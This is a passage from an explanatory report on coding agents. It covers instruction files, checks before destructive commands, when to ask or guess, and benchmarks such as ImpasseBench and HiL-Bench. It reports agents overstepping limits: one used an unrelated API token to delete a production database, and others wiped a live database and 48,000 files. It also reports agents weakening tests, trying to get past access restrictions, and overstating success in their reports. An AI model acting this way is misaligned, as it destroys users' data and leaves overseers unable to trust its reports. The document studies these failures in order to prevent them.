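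The developer's request may also settle the matter. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) gives the example of a web service whose existing functions return task numbers as integers. If the developer now asks for text and says that this takes precedence over the existing functions, the agent should comply, however consistent the old code is.

Reading the file and the code side by side is a less reliable way to find out which is wrong. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026) planted errors in Java functions and in their documentation. The seven models' detection rates rose by 55 to 77 percentage points when the documentation was wrong, but by only 14 to 43 when the code was wrong. A model that compares the two may therefore miss a fault in the code, which is a reason to be cautious about any general rule of trusting the code over the file. *CASCADE* (2026) argues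 that running a test can expose mismatches that reading misses. A failed test shows only that the two disagree, though, so the assistant needs other evidence to establish which one the team wants.

Some instructions should hold even when all the code violates them. If AGENTS.md forbids writing customers' addresses to the logs and three old modules do it anyway, the agent should not add a fourth. Xu and Wu's sentence makes no exception for such cases. It suits developers who know their instruction files are neglected, but Xu and Wu recommend that makers of agents use it as a default for everyone, which is riskier. A safer version would tell the agent to check which source changed last, follow the code only where the file merely describes it, and never rewrite existing code to settle a conflict. No one has measured how well that would work.

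### What to write in the file

Xu and Wu distinguish rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and no change to the code can make it false. "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, so an agent can check it. But teams often phrase descriptions as commands. "Use print() for progress messages" could be a decision about all future work or a note on what the code looked like when someone wrote the instruction.

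A single line can also mix the two. "Run `pytest tests/unit` before committing" contains a lasting rule and a folder name that may change. It helps to write them separately, as in these lines for the shop:

| Line in AGENTS.md | Kind | How to keep it right |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests before committing. | Rule | Change it only if the team changes its mind |
| The test command is `pytest tests/unit`. | Description | A script can check that the folder exists and that some tests ran |
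| Exports use the helper in `shop/exports.py`. | Description | The agent can open the file and look at recent exports |
| Store money in whole cents in new code. | Rule | Give the date and the reason |
| Older pages still use decimals. Don't convert them unless the task asks for it. | Description, then rule | Delete both sentences when the migration is finished |

The last two lines would remove the ambiguity in the earlier example by explaining why the code differs from the rule and forbidding unrequested rewriting like Codex CLI's.

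Most of what an agent can find on its own should stay out of the instruction file. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the file to requirements that the project's other documentation doesn't already cover. Anthropic now has a command that suggests cutting folder layouts, library lists and architecture overviews from CLAUDE.md, while keeping pitfalls, reasons and conventions that differ from the defaults. Anthropic also recommends keeping the file under 200 lines and making instructions specific enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" rather than a request for proper formatting.

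Instructions to run checks need particular care, because agents may run the checks more often than intended. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are reusable instruction packages that an agent loads for certain tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, they found 182 cases in which a skill made a successful run much more expensive, and excessive checking was the main cause in 67 of them. A line such as "Run the full test suite after every edit" could have the same effect in an instruction file. It is better to say which tests to run during the work and which to run once at the end.

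The best place to correct a description is in the pull request that makes it false, because the person making the change knows what has changed. Treude and Baltes's check for vanished names can run automatically on every pull request and catch some of the corrections people forget to make. Steps that must happen every time, such as a style check before each commit, belong in a hook, which is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point whatever the model does.

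## Checking what a command will change

The effect of a command depends on where it runs. Suppose the online shop's agent runs `DELETE FROM orders` to clear fifty made-up orders before a trial export. This is harmless on the test database, but on the live one it deletes 200,000 real orders. A setting, often called `DATABASE_URL`, determines which database the command reaches, so the agent can't tell from the command alone.

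A wrong belief about code usually does less harm than a wrong belief about the environment. The mistake in the code ends up in a file, where a test or a reviewer may catch it, and the repository's history keeps the earlier version. A wrong belief about the environment can do damage as soon as the command runs, often to data that no repository stores. There may also be no error message. For example, if two databases both have an `orders` table, a command meant for one can succeed on the other.

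### April: the PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It found an API token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single delete request.

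When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether environments shared the volume. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but this one fits the request, which named a volume but no environment. The published accounts don't establish whether staging and production shared a volume or the agent used the wrong one.

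Looking up which services used the volume should have revealed the mistake. Reading the documentation would also have shown a warning that the API call permanently deletes the volume and its data. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee quoted this warning to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Railway's 48-hour undo period covered only deletions made through its dashboard.

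Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited to one environment. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes project tokens that could be, so narrower tokens existed. Crane's token had the broadest access available, although its only purpose was to manage web domains. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice between them obvious.

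They also give different accounts of the backups. Crane found that the volume's backups had disappeared with it, leaving a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Abdelwahab says that Railway also kept copies at another site, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete, so early reports of a permanent loss are out of date.

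The extra copies limited the loss, but Crane could not have counted on them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't confirm whether recovery was possible. The company has since extended the 48-hour undo period to API deletions (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

### July: a live database in place of a disposable one

On 28 July, Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a personal website while repairing its structure. The developer had given it access to the database, which was hosted on Supabase. According to the developer's Reddit post, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the loss happened within ten minutes of starting. One report in the same record dates it to early August, but articles about it were published on 30 July.

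The site used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through migrations, files of commands that change the structure step by step. To plan a new migration, older versions of Prisma replay all the earlier ones in a disposable database called the shadow database. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds like a harmless comparison, and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address.

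The command was safe only if that address led to a database nobody needed. Comparing it with the database address the website used would have shown that they were the same. Checking the tables would also have shown that the database was needed, since they held nearly 130 records about software tools, as well as users and reviews. Prisma's documentation also warned against using one address for both purposes.

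Some accounts describe the tables as deleted and others as empty. The details in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report based on the developer's post, suggest that both are right. Prisma reset all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an out-of-date migrations folder. Two tables, for blog posts and API keys, were missing from that folder, so they disappeared entirely.

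The agent then stopped and reported that it had destroyed the database. Partial backups and copies elsewhere limited the loss, and the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The loss was possible because of the unrestricted access, and the old migrations made the repair harder.

### September: 48,000 files behind Windows junctions

The third incident happened during work on software for analysing historical stock options. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published on 25 September, reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since deleted the original Reddit post, so the details now depend on press accounts.

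InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026), gives the fullest figures. The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, called the "mirror". But the mirror contained 614 junctions (Windows folders that only point to another location), which pointed to the live files.

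A cleanup script deleted everything it reached through the junctions. According to a French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written the script. It treated everything under the mirror folder as part of the mirror. Listing the junctions, or the real location of each file, would have shown that some files were not. Counting the files would also have given a warning, because the script deleted about 55,550 and only about 7,300 were supposed to go. Some accounts give a total larger than 48,218 because they include the files that were supposed to go.

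Git could not restore the files because the script had also deleted its stored copies. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but it no longer had their contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable and reports criticism of the developer for having no remote backup. It is unclear whether the developer later found the files elsewhere.

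### How rare such losses are

Press reports are a poor guide to how common such losses are, because dramatic losses attract attention. The 11 cases of hard-to-reverse damage among Tang and colleagues' 16,118 breakdowns are about one in 1,500 breakdowns, or roughly five per 10,000 sessions. If the same rate applied at a large company whose developers run thousands of sessions a week, the company would see such damage regularly.

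Eleven cases are too few to give a precise rate, but such a low figure supports reserving the most careful checks for the few commands that can destroy something, rather than slowing down every command.

### When an agent has enough evidence to stop

The PocketOS agent met an obstacle and looked for a way around it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents respond to obstacles they cannot remove. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, published in October, takes 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks from ten Python repositories and adds one of 12 faults to the environment. Six of the faults, such as a read-only source folder, need outside help. Three prevent testing but still allow useful edits, and two disappear if the agent tries again. With the last, the reported bug is already absent.

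Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps. For most faults, the researchers defined in advance what evidence an agent needed to recognise the problem. With a read-only folder, for example, the agent had to see a refused edit and then either check who owned the folder or fail to change its permissions. A program marked the step at which each run met this standard.

Of the runs that needed outside help, 98.6% gathered enough evidence, after about 7.5 steps on average. Yet 33.5% of runs used up their whole budget.

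The researchers then repeated the runs with a tool that let the agent hand the task to a human, and instructions on when to use it. The table covers only faults that needed outside help, and only pairs of runs in which the agent had enough evidence both times, so its first figure is 34.0% rather than 33.5%.

| After gathering enough evidence | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Used up the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
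| Stopped within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Average number of further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Tried an improper workaround | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The improper workarounds included weakening tests and trying to get past access restrictions. Every workaround the researchers detected in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Many agents without the tool kept going even though they could have ended the run honestly by submitting their work as unverified. The study doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of its instructions.

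The effect also varied greatly between models. The share of runs that used up the budget fell by 73.3 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, while the two GPT-5.6 models never used it up even without the tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B handed over only 19.7% of the tasks that needed help. The researchers gave this model's harness a monitor that recognised the evidence and prompted the agent to review what it could still do. On 102 tasks from another benchmark, handovers rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. After a handover, a script removed the fault and the agent continued, which raised the share of solved tasks from 7.6% to 21.8%.

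Making it easier to stop had a small downside. In ten runs with a temporary fault, agents handed over without having changed any code, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra. Almost all of the handover messages named the obstacle, but 35.7% didn't fully describe the agent's own progress. After a risky command, a person needs that description first, because it shows what the agent has already changed.

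ImpasseBench tests whether agents stop when they are stuck. It shows that refusing access isn't enough by itself, since some agents look for another way in. Its tests use isolated copies of public projects with no valuable data to lose, so it doesn't measure how often an obstacle leads an agent to delete something important.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with the means they have, soon enough for it to matter. A command's name doesn't show whether its effects are reversible. In April, a Railway volume deleted through the dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, but one deleted through the API could not be restored. A command that sounds like a comparison, such as `prisma migrate diff`, can wipe a database.

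Whatever is needed to undo an action must also survive it. Git can normally restore a deleted file, but not if the script that deleted the file also deleted Git's own data. A backup stored in a volume is useless if someone deletes the volume. Some actions can't be undone, such as the shop's agent sending a test email to 10,000 real customers.

### Before a destructive command

Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to delete the fifty test orders. The agent should take these steps immediately before running the command, using the same connection and settings that the command will use.

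1. **Print the target.** For a database, this means the server and database name with the password left out. For files, it means the full path. The agent should replace variables such as `DATABASE_URL` with their actual values, and check every address if the command takes more than one. In July, the dangerous address was in an additional option.

2. **Resolve links.** A folder may point to another folder, and a server name may be an alias for a different machine. On Windows, `dir /AL /S` lists junctions and other links below the current folder. On Linux, `realpath` prints the real location of a path.

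3. **Confirm which environment it is.** The name `shop_test` is a clue, but the contents are better evidence. If the newest order arrived two minutes ago, real customers are probably using the database. A team can make this easier by storing the environment's name in a small table in each database.

4. **List what the command will affect.** The agent can first run a query that selects orders with the same condition as the planned deletion. If it expects fifty and gets 200,000, it should stop. A list of files should give their real locations, because junctions can make live files look like part of a test folder.

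5. **Confirm a tested backup.** The agent should find out when the backup was made, whether the planned command could destroy it too, and when someone last restored data from it. If nobody ever has, the agent should tell the developer that the backup is untested.

6. **Prefer a reversible form.** The agent can rename a folder today and delete it next week. In many databases, it can delete rows inside a transaction, which allows it to check the number deleted and cancel before the change becomes final.

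7. **Obtain approval.** The request should include what the agent learned in the earlier steps, for example: "Delete 50 orders from `shop_test` on the test server? The last backup is from 2 a.m., and we restored from it successfully on Monday." The approval covers only those fifty orders. If the number or the target changes, the agent needs to ask again.

An agent should not treat an error message as approval. Madden cites database tools whose error messages include the option, such as `--accept-data-loss`, that overrides a safeguard. The agent can learn from such a message how to continue, but not whether the developer wants it to.

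The agent can carry out the first four steps and the sixth itself. It can also look up a backup's date, but the team must make the backup, keep it out of the agent's reach and practise restoring it. The developer is the one who gives approval. For a temporary file that the agent created a minute ago, checking the path is enough. If the agent requests approval for every such file, the developer will soon approve requests without reading them.

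### What permissions should prevent

An agent can skip any of these steps or do them badly. Crane's project had written rules against destructive commands, and the developer in the September incident had told the agent not to touch the original files. Permissions are more dependable because they still apply when the agent has misunderstood the situation. In each incident, a limit set beforehand would probably have prevented the loss.

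| Incident | Limit the developer could set | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| April | Keep production tokens out of every file the agent can open | The agent would have had no token for the delete request |
| July | Allow the agent only to read the live database, and give it a copy to change | The database would have refused the wipe |
| September | Make the live files read-only for the agent's account | The script could not have deleted them |

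A narrower token might not have saved the PocketOS database. Crane's token was for managing the domains of the company's services, so a narrower one may still have needed access to production. According to Crane, Railway didn't limit such tokens to particular operations, so a token for managing domains could also delete storage.

Madden blames these losses on the tools rather than the agents. Prisma 8 no longer has a shadow database or a command that resets everything. Each database also records the version of its structure, and a migration planned for a different version won't run. Madden works for Prisma and is promoting the new version, but the argument is sound, if limited, since an agent can't run a command that doesn't exist. Madden admits that no tool can stop an agent with the production login from connecting directly and running any command.

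The approval step also needs enforcement. Crane suggests requiring people to type a volume's name or confirm by text message before a deletion. An agent can type the name too, so the confirmation should go through a channel that only the developer can use. The harness should hold the command until the developer answers. A delay before the deletion becomes final would also give the developer time to reverse a mistaken approval.

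## Choosing between checking, asking and going ahead

An agent should always get the developer's approval before running a destructive command, but most gaps in its knowledge are less dangerous. For example, the agent adding the shop's CSV export doesn't know which date format the accountants need. It can look for the answer in the project, ask the developer, or pick a format and carry on. Each option has drawbacks, and comparing them gives the agent a rough way to choose.

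### A simple cost rule

The rule below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It uses five quantities, with all costs in minutes:

- *p* is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong.
- *L* is the cost if the guess is wrong.
- *q* is the cost of a question, including the interruption and the wait for an answer.
- *c* is the cost of a check, such as opening a file or running a command.
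- *r* is the chance that the check settles the matter.

Going ahead on a guess has an expected loss of *pL*, and asking has a loss of *q*. Without a check, the agent should choose the option with the lower expected loss, which is min(*pL*, *q*).

A check always costs *c*. If it settles the matter, there is nothing more to pay. If it doesn't, the agent still has to choose between guessing and asking. The average cost of checking first is therefore *c* + (1 − *r*) · min(*pL*, *q*), and a check is worth making when

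*c* < *r* · min(*pL*, *q*)

Suppose asking a question takes 10 minutes, while checking takes half a minute and settles the matter 80% of the time. The table gives the average time lost with each option for three decisions at the shop.

| Decision | *p* | *L* | Go ahead | Ask | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date format for the accountants | 0.3 | 60 | 18 | 10 | 2.5 | Check, then ask if unsettled |
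| Wording of a column heading | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.6 | Go ahead and state the assumption |
| Which database a deletion will reach | 0.02 | 2,000 | 40 | 10 | 2.5 | Check, then ask |

For the date format, the agent can open an older export that the accountants already use. If there isn't one, it should ask, because a wrong guess would cause more trouble on average than asking. The column heading is so easy to change that even a half-minute search isn't quite worth it.

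The agent is 98% sure that the deletion will reach the test database, but it should not rely on that. Asking is better than guessing whenever *p*, the chance that the guess is wrong, is greater than *q*/*L*. For this deletion, *p* is 2% and *q*/*L* is only 0.5%. Even if a check confirms which database it is, the agent still needs approval, because the check can't establish whether the developer wants those orders deleted.

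One of the rule's simplifying assumptions is that an inconclusive check leaves *p* unchanged, but what the check finds is often evidence. Suppose the agent had put the chance of a wrong date format at 10%, so that guessing would waste 6 minutes on average. If it then finds two different formats in the older exports, 30% may be more realistic, and it should ask.

The rule also assumes that the developer answers correctly. If there is a 2% chance of a wrong answer about the database, the expected loss from asking is 10 + 0.02 × 2,000 = 50 minutes, which is more than for guessing. The agent should then make *L* smaller first, with a tested backup or a deletion that it can cancel, rather than guess.

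The rule gives a minute of the agent's time the same weight as a minute of the developer's. Most people would value the agent's time less, which further strengthens the case for checking.

### When the agent misjudges its own guess

But the agent has to estimate *p*, and agents are often bad at this. The agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, for example, could barely tell correct code from faulty code. An agent may also not notice that it is making an assumption, in which case it won't estimate *p* at all.

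A poor estimate of *p* matters little when deciding whether to check, but it can matter when deciding whether to ask. With the numbers above, checking the date format is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 1%, so an agent that puts *p* at 5% when it is really 30% will still open the older export. If the export doesn't settle the matter, the agent will go ahead without asking, because it expects a guess to waste 3 minutes on average. It should ask, because the true average is 18 minutes.

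Agents should make quick checks by default, without first estimating their confidence. For actions that could do serious damage, such as deleting data, emailing customers or changing production, they should decide whether to ask based on the kind of action, not an estimate of the risk. No agent can reliably tell a 0.2% risk from a 2% risk, and when the possible damage is this serious, that difference determines whether it should ask.

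*L* can be hard to estimate too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, what will happen to its output, or what safeguards exist outside the model. An agent that has not looked for a backup doesn't know whether recovering from a deletion would take five minutes or a week.

### What developers say they want

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these, 57% said they wanted an agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

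These wishes partly match the problems developers had run into. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%). Of the developers who gave that reason, 66% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. Only 34% had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command.

The respondents behind the 57% figure were probably thinking of ambiguities that would have changed the result. Kim and colleagues found that real requests are usually brief, so almost every task leaves something open, and developers can't want a question each time. The survey didn't cover how large a difference justifies an interruption.

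Preferences also vary from person to person. Wu and colleagues asked how much independence developers gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. These two factors left most of the variation unexplained, but the result suggests that a vendor can't find one good default just by sorting tasks into types.

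The sample was not representative. The researchers recruited people through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, and they discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because the respondent finished too quickly.

A smaller survey suggests that engineers prefer fewer, better-timed interruptions. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred an agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

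Shukla and colleagues then built an agent, also called Hedwig, that learns how often to check in. It records which actions a developer approves, rejects or corrects. A small statistical model, separate from the language model, uses this history and features such as the size of a change to decide whether the next action needs approval. The decision therefore doesn't depend only on the agent's confidence in itself.

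In a test with 11 file changes, the researchers simulated a cautious developer. A language model judged that four of the changes needed a check-in with this developer. Hedwig stopped for all four and stopped unnecessarily twice. Claude Code, with the same preferences written in CLAUDE.md, stopped for two of the four and never stopped unnecessarily. For a simulated permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig stopped four times and Claude Code never did.

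This shows only that the method can work, since the test used so few changes and no real developers. The researchers prefer Hedwig's extra stops because they count each one as two seconds of the developer's time. Two seconds may be enough to press a key, but understanding an unfamiliar change takes longer.

### The case against frequent questions

Each question interrupts the developer's other work, and too many questions make delegating pointless. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 38% said they did a task without an agent when guiding and correcting one would take more effort. One respondent wrote, "I end up spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions". This complaint applies to careless guessing as much as to frequent questions, since both leave the developer to supply the missing facts.

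Developers may also answer less carefully when requests are frequent. In the same survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The survey can't establish that frequent requests were the cause, but it shows that an approval is weaker evidence of consent than it seems. A system like Hedwig could also treat careless approvals as a sign of trust, although it records how carefully developers review changes.

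Combining questions into one message can save time. Suppose an agent has six uncertainties, each with a 10% chance of a wrong guess that would take 30 minutes to repair. Each guess loses 3 minutes on average, which is too little to justify a question that takes the developer 10 minutes to answer. All six guesses together lose 18 minutes on average, so one message covering them is worth sending if the developer can answer it in about 10 minutes. The best time to send it is after the agent has read the relevant code but before it has written much code that depends on the answers.

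A question causes the longest delay when nobody is there to answer it. If a developer hands over a task at 6 p.m. and returns at 9 a.m., an agent that stops straight away wastes 15 hours, so *q* = 900 minutes. An agent following the rule would then guess the date format, which is reasonable. But it would also run the deletion, because 40 is less than 900, and that is plainly wrong.

The whole job doesn't have to wait for one answer. The agent can leave the fifty test orders where they are, finish the export and put the question at the top of its report, so postponing the deletion does very little harm. Average harm is also a poor guide when a rare loss would be disastrous or would fall on people who never accepted the risk, such as the drivers whose bookings disappeared in the PocketOS incident.

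The agents that Baumann and colleagues studied seldom asked for clarification, but that doesn't show they asked too little, because on many turns there is nothing worth asking. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Instead of approving every action, those users seem to prefer to watch the work and step in, which works only while someone is watching.

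### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current edition on 29 October 2026 and names faithfulness to human intent as one of its five central values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), which compares the current and previous editions, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that a model that receives an ambiguous request should cover the plausible meanings if it can, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative.

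The new edition also warns models not to treat a prediction of what a user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. For the shop's missing row limit, an agent may predict that the team would settle on 50,000 rows. It can build the export with that number, but it should present the number as a proposal.

The October 2025 edition gave more detail on guessing. When a user's intent was unclear, OpenAI wanted the model to give an answer that fit several meanings or make a "safe guess", stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. Agents were to lean towards caution and minimise the expected harm from irreversible misunderstandings. This resembles the cost rule but gives extra weight to permanent losses.

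That edition also required the model and the user to share an understanding of which goals the model could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to pause. But it advised against trivial questions and warned that constant confirmations could teach users to approve everything automatically. Mowshowitz considers the two editions similar in philosophy and practice, so these passages are probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants.

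The rule that a model should limit and communicate its side effects is now a default that users can override with an explicit instruction. Previously, no user could override it. This change particularly affects risky work. Mowshowitz regrets it, but reports that Claude Opus judged that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. Either way, a team that wants firm limits should set them through permissions.

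Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The difference may be small for everyday gaps in what an assistant knows during a coding task, because OpenAI's rules also leave a lot to judgment. For example, OpenAI says its guidance on side effects has to be balanced against finishing the task quickly and effectively, but gives no formula for balancing them.

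The planning instructions for Codex are more concrete, separating discoverable facts from preferences. A team can be even more specific in its own instruction file. For example, the shop could use its AGENTS.md to tell agents to ask before changing who can download customers' details, but to choose column headings without asking.

A published rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour, however. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

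### Going ahead on an assumption

An agent that goes ahead should make a wrong guess easy to correct. For the date format, it can define `DATE_FORMAT` once and use it throughout the export, so that the developer can correct one line instead of having to find the format in eight functions. Putting the uncertain part in its own commit also helps, as does leaving work that depends heavily on the guess until last.

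The agent also has to state the assumption where the developer will read it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 56% of developers inspected the changed lines of agent-written code, but only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions. Most developers would therefore miss an assumption that appears only in the session log. The final reply and the pull request description are better places, and a comment beside the code helps whoever edits it later.

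The agent should mention only the assumptions that would change the result if they were wrong, explain what each is based on and say how to change it. In a list of thirty assumptions, most of them about variable names, a user could easily miss the one about who may download customers' addresses.

Agents' reports are often unreliable even about the work itself. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared 435 reports sampled from the SWE-chat collection with the session records and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they supported, so some of these claims may have been true.

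The researchers also studied 339 such claims that developers had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One developer reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and said the change "ensures tables exist", but the same errors appeared after a restart. The routine had been discarding all its database commands because each block began with a comment.

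The agent had added the calls but had not restarted the server to see whether the tables appeared. If it had reported both facts, the developer would have known what to test.

Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The recorded time excludes the time developers spent reading and thinking before they replied, so the total time was longer. Many unfaithful claims go unchallenged, and the study can't measure the harm they cause.

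A useful report separates what the agent tested from what it didn't. For the shop's export, it could read:

> Dates look like 2026-12-05, as in the customer export. I haven't confirmed that the accountants' software accepts this format. You can change it through `DATE_FORMAT` in `shop/exports.py`. I exported the 50 orders in the test database and checked the row count and columns. I haven't tried an export as large as the live one.

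This is more useful than "The export is complete and fully tested", even if the code is the same. The developer can send a sample file to the accountants and knows that a slow export is still possible.

A harness could also check a report before the developer receives it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the session's records. On 419 reports, its macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports) was 93.06%. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. But the detector examines only what a report contains, so it can't flag an assumption that the agent never mentioned.

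### Fallback code that hides a wrong guess

An agent's code can hide an assumption even when its report is honest. Fallback code uses a substitute when something is missing or fails. Suppose the agent assumes that the shop keeps its export settings in `config/export.json` and writes this:

```python
try:
    settings = load_settings("config/export.json")
except FileNotFoundError:
    settings = {"date_format": "%m/%d/%Y"}
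```

If the file is really in another folder, the program still runs, but it uses American dates and produces an export that looks normal. A test that only checks whether the export exists will pass.

The accountants' software expects the day first, so it reads 04/03/2026, meant as 3 April, as 4 March. It may reject 04/25/2026, because there is no month 25, but it will accept any date with a day of 12 or lower. The accountants may not notice until their monthly totals look wrong, and by then they will have to correct weeks of records.

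Without the fallback, the first run would have stopped with an error naming the missing file, and the agent could have fixed the path within a minute. The fallback leaves *p* the same but makes *L* much larger, because it delays discovery of the mistake. Code that silently skips whatever it can't process has a similar effect. The routine that discarded its database commands did this, and the problem appeared only when other parts of the program needed the tables.

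Some fallbacks are sensible, such as showing a grey placeholder when a product photo is missing, because customers can see that the photo is missing and can still place an order. But if the code can't check whether someone is a manager and lets them download customers' addresses anyway, any member of staff could get those addresses.

An agent should add a fallback only if the substitute result is acceptable or the team has asked for a fallback. Otherwise, the code should stop with an error that names what is missing. If the agent does add a fallback, the code should log a warning each time it uses the fallback, and the agent should mention the fallback in its report.

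The agent can test a fallback by causing the failure on purpose. In a disposable copy of the project, it can rename the settings file, run the export and check whether anyone would notice the difference. It should also run the export once with the real settings and confirm that the program loaded them, because a successful run doesn't show which branch of the code produced the file.

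## How well agents ask for missing information

When an agent lacks information it needs for a task, it can ask the developer a clarifying question instead of guessing. To do this well, it has to notice that something is missing, recognize that the project doesn't contain the answer, and phrase the question so that the reply is useful. Several recent benchmarks test these skills. The strictest is HiL-Bench, released in April 2026 by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations for AI models.

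### Tasks that agents can't finish by guessing

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 150 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database tasks from the BIRD benchmark. In the database tasks, an agent turns a plain-language question into an SQL database query. Specialists edited each task to create three to five blockers. A blocker is missing, ambiguous or contradictory information, or a fault in the environment, that prevents correct completion. All 1,131 blockers in HiL-Bench are problems with information.

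| Kind of blocker | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick" |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | A query must cover "countries in the Middle East", and people draw that list differently |
| Contradictory information | 22% | A question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south |

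The answers exist only in a private list, so an agent can't find them in the code or the database. They are also too specific to guess. A common default such as three retries doesn't count as a blocker, but a precise timeout in milliseconds can. The researchers kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model came close to a 90% pass rate with all the answers.

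Agents ask questions through a tool called `ask_human()`. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with the private list. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Each question can resolve only one blocker, and an agent must resolve them all to pass a task.

### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions in two ways:

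- Precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker.
- Recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve.

An agent could get high recall by asking about everything, or high precision by asking only one safe question. Ask-F1 combines precision and recall using the same formula as StateMirror's F1 score: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions. Only four of the questions are relevant, and they resolve four of the blockers. The agent's recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. A simple average of precision and recall would be 44%, which is far too high for an agent that asked 46 irrelevant questions.

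### What the first models scored

Trinh and colleagues gave each model three attempts at every task and counted the task as passed if any attempt succeeded. The "full information" column gives the pass rate when the task included every answer from the start.

| Model | Full information | Had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
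| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
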